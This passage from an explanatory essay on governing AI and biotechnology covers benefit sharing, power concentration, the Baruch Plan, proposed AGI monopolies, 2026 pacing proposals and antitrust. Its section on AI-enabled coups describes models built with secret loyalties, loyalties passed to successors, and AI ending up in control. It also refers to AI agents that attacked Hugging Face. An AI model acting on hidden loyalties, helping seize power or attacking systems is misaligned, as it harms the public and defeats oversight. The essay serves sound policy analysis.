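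States that do not own the technology most often ask for computing power. A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres has since sought up to $3 billion for one. That is 0.4% of the five hyperscalers' projected capital spending for 2026. Current AI, a foundation that France launched at the 2025 Paris summit with other governments, charities and companies, started with $400 million for public-interest projects. India uses its own budget to offer researchers and start-ups subsidised time on about 38,000 chips, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone uses. India decides who uses these chips, but American companies design most of them, and the US government can restrict future shipments.

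Open weights give a country more control, but only over the current version unless the country can train the next one itself. In 2025, Swiss public universities used a national supercomputer to train Apertus, an open model covering more than a thousand languages. Few countries have such a machine, and Apertus was much less capable than the leading models.

Revenue sharing would leave the technology with its owners. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an unprecedented size. Suppose a company promises 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a company earning $200 billion would owe $1 billion, and one earning $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. The best time to ask for the promise is while such profits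 are unlikely, because it then costs the company little.

A company that promises to share its profits may want to revise the promise once those profits look likely. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest ones, with the excess going to the non-profit that controlled the company. It removed the cap in a 2025 reorganisation and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. Foreign governments had no say, although the non-profit's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

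Owners of the technology offer other states a role in decisions less often than any other kind of share. Some researchers have proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, where each member state has one vote regardless of how much it pays. No group of governments is known to be building a frontier model this way. Wealthy states can buy shares in AI companies, as Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has done in OpenAI, but a minority stake brings dividends and information more than a say over what the company releases.

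| What the owner shares | Example | What the recipient decides | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccine under Article 12 | How to use the doses it gets | Production |
| Licences and know-how | Article 12's "options" | How much to make | Later inventions |
| Computing power | India's subsidised chips | Who uses them | Design and supply of new chips |
| Model weights | Open-weight models | How to use and change the model | Training of the next one |
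| Revenue | Windfall clause | How to spend it, if donors allow | All technical decisions |
| Votes | A laboratory like CERN | Its part of every joint decision | A vote of its own |

### Does a share buy participation in oversight?

Supporters of benefit sharing often argue that it serves safety as well as fairness, because states will accept rules, reports and inspections more readily if they get something in return. Their usual model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that accept its inspectors. Almost every state has joined, but many would have done so anyway, out of fear of their neighbours' bombs or under pressure from allies. The aid may also have encouraged weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving certain technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to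 pursue nuclear weapons, though states that already wanted a bomb may simply have sought more help.

Influenza gives the argument only modest support. Countries supplied samples for decades without being promised vaccine, and press reports in August 2007 described Indonesia as the only country withholding H5N1. The framework did not guarantee sharing. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China, which had endorsed the framework, had kept samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from American laboratories for more than a year.

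Help seems likely to work when a government is willing but short of staff. Several members of the Biological Weapons Convention do not file their yearly returns because they lack staff, and paying for an official to compile them would deal with the problem directly. Such help would do little about Iran, which demands more cooperation under Article X but has also blocked agreement on other parts of the same talks.

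The clearest AI case is the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment and investments, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it under security terms that both governments had backed. As the argument predicts, access to American technology led G42 to comply with Washington's rules. But that access gave the Emirates no say in how the United States oversees its own developers.

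Offering a share of the technology can't draw in the United States and China, the states whose participation matters most, because they already own it. It could matter more for countries that host large data centres, or that chips pass through on the way to buyers under export controls. For these countries, the form of the share matters. Open weights and donated vaccines cannot be taken back, so they give the recipient independence but no continuing reason to cooperate. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that depends on new shipments has a reason to keep obeying the supplier's rules.

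## Could international oversight itself put too much power in few hands?

Countries would have no alternative if one organisation could stop AI or biology projects anywhere in the world, whereas a country that relies on American chips can at least look for another supplier. The organisation would need the power to find out where the work happens, enter buildings, order people to stop and punish those who refuse. Its founders might be honest, but staff and governments change, and whoever later gained control would have the same powers and could use safety as a pretext for closing a rival's laboratory.

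The organisation might also exempt its strongest members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly exempts five nuclear powers. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a similar effect because it gives the United States and China vetoes over inspections.

If an overseer bans a tool but exempts some members, those members can become its only holders. Something similar happened with smallpox. Around the time WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their virus samples or sent them to approved sites. Soon only two of these sites remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO inspects both, and its members have repeatedly postponed destroying the stocks. Having so few holders made an accident less likely, but the Soviet Union was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon.

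Power could also become concentrated without an overseer. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* warns that poor coordination between countries would probably leave AI's benefits and power with a small number of people. A few companies and two governments already hold most of that power. An overseer would take some of it from them, and whether power became more or less concentrated would depend on how the overseer was designed.

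### Bohr and the Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied atomic bomb project after escaping occupied Denmark in 1943. He thought no country could keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a secret British and American weapon would start an arms race. He wanted the two governments to tell Stalin about the project, without technical details, and to propose joint control before anyone used the bomb. Churchill dismissed the idea in May 1944. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing. Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so the secrecy damaged trust while hiding little from the Soviets.

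In 1950 Bohr wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which every country could see what the others were doing. Such openness would reduce the need for a powerful overseer, because states could check one another. But Stalin's government, which depended on secrecy at home, would have had to give up far more than the United States.

A US State Department report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. It argued that inspectors would always struggle to catch cheating in plants that governments ran themselves. Under its plan, only the authority could run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government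 seized those on its soil, other countries would still have theirs.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN that June. He added a rule that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would ban the bomb, destroy existing ones within three months, and agree on control afterwards. Moscow had reason to distrust Baruch's version. America's friends had a majority at the UN, so they would have dominated the authority, whose staff would have owned mines and searched for ore inside the Soviet Union. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs, and its scientists would have known how to make more even after giving them up. Stalin also wanted the bomb, and had ordered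 a crash programme in August 1945. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. Even a less suspicious Soviet government might have refused this one, because it would have had to give up its chance of a bomb before the United States gave up anything.

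### One project instead of many

Some people want a similar monopoly for AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to build the most advanced systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Others favour a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

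A single project would end the race among former competitors, so its managers could delay a model to run safety tests without losing customers to a rival. They could also put the best security staff in one place, and foreign inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

But a national project might speed up the race between countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals would see an American project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. The security advantage is also uncertain, since a single project would concentrate secrets in one place and attract spies. The Manhattan Project was among the most closely guarded in history, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb.

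Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, tentatively opposed a single Western AI project in 2024, largely because it would concentrate power. Today an employee who objects to a company's conduct can join a competitor, and that competitor's researchers can test the company's claims. When Anthropic shut down two models under the government's June order, its customers could turn to OpenAI. A monopoly would remove these checks, even if twenty governments ran it together.

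An international project would formally deny control to any one government, but the country hosting the computers could seize them. Spreading the computers among several countries, as the 1946 report proposed for atomic plants, would make a seizure less useful but theft easier, because each site would hold a copy of the model. Several projects under common security rules would keep some competition, though they might still race each other.

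### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how AI could let a few people take over a country. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to help. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got in and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the soldiers' half-hearted obedience.

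AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this check. A head of state could replace people with systems designed to obey him alone. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its models, and an army might then unknowingly deploy weapons that obeyed someone else. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A few insiders could also have sole use of a model far better than any other at cyber attacks, weapons design and planning. This is more likely if AI takes over AI research, because a company with a small lead could then extend it quickly before outsiders noticed.

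Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and have auditors check those models for secret loyalties. Companies should keep records of how staff use their strongest systems and give several independent groups access to the same abilities. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no official should command enough of it to take power alone.

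Much of this depends on AI replacing people, and AI is still far better at computer work than at physical work. Drones, for example, need people to repair and supply them. Davidson and his co-authors reply that small forces have carried out successful coups, so plotters need to replace only the people who would refuse to take part.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A dictator's AI agents might be no more obedient than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but if a reckless one went ahead, the AI might end up in control.

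The safeguards have their own problems. Giving more groups access to a dangerous ability makes a leak more likely. A model that refuses to help with coups must also determine which side is lawful, and in a constitutional crisis both sides may have lawyers supporting their claims. Keeping records and using several suppliers have fewer drawbacks and would be sensible even if the danger turned out to be small. An international project would need them too, because its own security staff would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

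### Who would set the pace?

By late July 2026, several OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it. The headline's prisoner's dilemma is that each company might be better off if all slowed down, but a company that slows alone falls behind.

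Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the call far more prominent on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly controlled group of agents might do. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, since models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

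His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they could publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with China.

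In that version, the companies would have had a large part in setting the pace. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would give the decision to officials. An agency could block training, internal use or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

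Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei had spent pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could switch it off. The objection is partly fair. Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, but officials can follow a procedure in bad faith, so companies would also need a right to go to court.

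China's objection resembles Moscow's in 1946. Amodei wants Beijing to accept limits while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run *Global Times* called this an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". China has its own reasons to say so, but a government in its position would find it hard to tell a safety measure from an effort to keep it behind.

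### Could companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing laws that protect joint research would only partly protect such an agreement.

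Safety is hard to use as a defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices said the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before acting on safety. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The consumers will need more than those statements to win, because executives can praise the same essay without having agreed to anything.

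Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint testing. An article in Lawfare suggests that regulators could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Officials seem open to something like this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical details of cyber threats, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop their products.

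Companies can share test methods and warnings without deciding together when anyone may release a model. If the pace of development is to be limited, a legislature can set the limit, and companies can obey it without a private agreement. A waiver allowing such an agreement would let the companies that benefit from the terms set them.

### Protecting the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American trucking is a well-known example. From 1935, a new long-distance carrier needed a federal licence, and existing carriers could object to its application. Licences became valuable property, then lost most of their value when Congress opened up the industry in 1980.

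Critics see the same motive in the pacing proposals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) gives the company more credit for admitting evaluators, because that is costly and binds only Anthropic, while the rest of the September plan would also bind its competitors.

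Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, repeats a claim that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Today's largest models use about 10^27, so the threshold would be about 1% of that and would cover much smaller developers. The EU already uses this threshold, but Congress could address the concern about smaller developers by adding a revenue test like California's.

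Other parts of the proposal fit the charge less well. If the waiting period covered only models better than the current best, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does, it would delay the leader while others caught up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have obeyed the regulations. A company mainly seeking protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

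In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. They may well be, but their motives matter less than the effects, because sincere people can still write rules that suit their own company.

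Companies can also weaken regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, recall that when campaigners sought bans on facial recognition, some technology companies began to support milder rules. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional and did not ban police use. Chesterman finds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. This may be the more common danger, because a weak law passes easily and gives legislators a reason not to go further.

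The government's own interests create another conflict. In June 2026, the month the government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, press reports said Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials who use a model against foreign targets have a reason to judge its risks leniently and to keep it from others. Barnett lists company influence among the things that could stop governments from restraining AI, but he thinks governments could still reverse that influence, and that society's dependence on AI would be harder to undo.

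### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) makes one of the best-known arguments for a very strong overseer. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a weapon from the few people who would use it.

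Ordinary policing would fail because it would miss some attackers. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon in a given year, that would be 800 people in a world of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight every year.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, the world will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless governments have become much better at prevention and cooperation. He discusses near-total surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, for dangers that one person could unleash, and effective global governance for dangers that come from states. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such powers could help a tyrant.

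The economist Bryan Caplan described that danger in 2008. He thought totalitarian governments weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer, richer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbours, so its tyranny might last much longer. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained in 2021 that the scholars studying humanity's survival were a small, unrepresentative group, and they wanted a more democratic approach. Another objection is that inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect one another. For example, a vaccine or a better detector can make a later discovery less dangerous.

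Even if a black ball exists, watching everyone is necessary only if the dangerous technology needs no scarce input. The scarce input for viruses is made-to-order DNA, and suppliers can screen orders without recording customers' private lives. Controlling the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would also intrude much less than Bostrom's cameras.

### Limiting the overseer

Designers of an oversight body can divide its authority. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it neglected safety. The new American body for reviewing dangerous biological research has a similar conflict of interest, because the agencies that fund the research set it up.

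Dividing authority among regulators can protect against capture without preventing action. Suppose a rival company has a 10% chance of capturing any one regulator and using it to close a harmless project, and any one regulator has an 80% chance of voting to stop a dangerous project. The table shows what happens with three independent regulators.

| Who must vote to stop a project | Chance that a rival can close a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
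|---|---|---|
| A single regulator | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 99% |
| Any two of three | 3% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two of three regulators to agree reduces both abuse and missed dangers compared with relying on a single regulator. Requiring all three to agree gives each a veto, which almost rules out abuse but misses half the dangers. The advantage of the two-vote rule disappears if the regulators are not independent, for example if one president can dismiss the heads of all three. Testing institutes in different countries would be harder to capture all at once, though Washington and Beijing would each probably insist on a veto.

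Published rules and expiry dates can limit an overseer, just as they can limit a company deciding who may use its tools. In 2020 a section of the Patriot Act that allowed American investigators to seize business records lapsed when Congress did not renew it. But legislators cannot judge a secret programme they know little about, and they often renew powers without much debate.

Courts can protect people whom an international overseer treats unfairly. In 2001 a UN sanctions committee froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. He had no chance to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that carried out the freeze against him. The Security Council created an ombudsperson's office the following year to review requests for removal from that list. An AI laboratory would need a ruling much sooner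 than the seven years Kadi waited.

Rotating staff makes it harder for inspectors to grow close to the people they inspect. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years. Rotation also loses experience, which would be a serious problem in AI because few people have the skills and most of them work for the companies being inspected. Inspectors who must leave soon may also hope for jobs at those companies, so a rotation rule needs a waiting period before they can take one.

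Outside auditors can check the overseer as well as the companies, but their independence depends on who pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a strong reason to keep its client happy. That incentive would be weaker if a public body paid evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, evaluators also have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

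The most important safeguards are limits on the overseer itself. It could have the power to stop a project but not to run one, and its staff could examine an AI model on the owner's premises without taking a copy. Anyone who took control of the overseer could then obstruct others but would not gain the technology. Its most powerful members should also accept the inspections they impose on others. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants, but not military sites, to international inspectors. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage.
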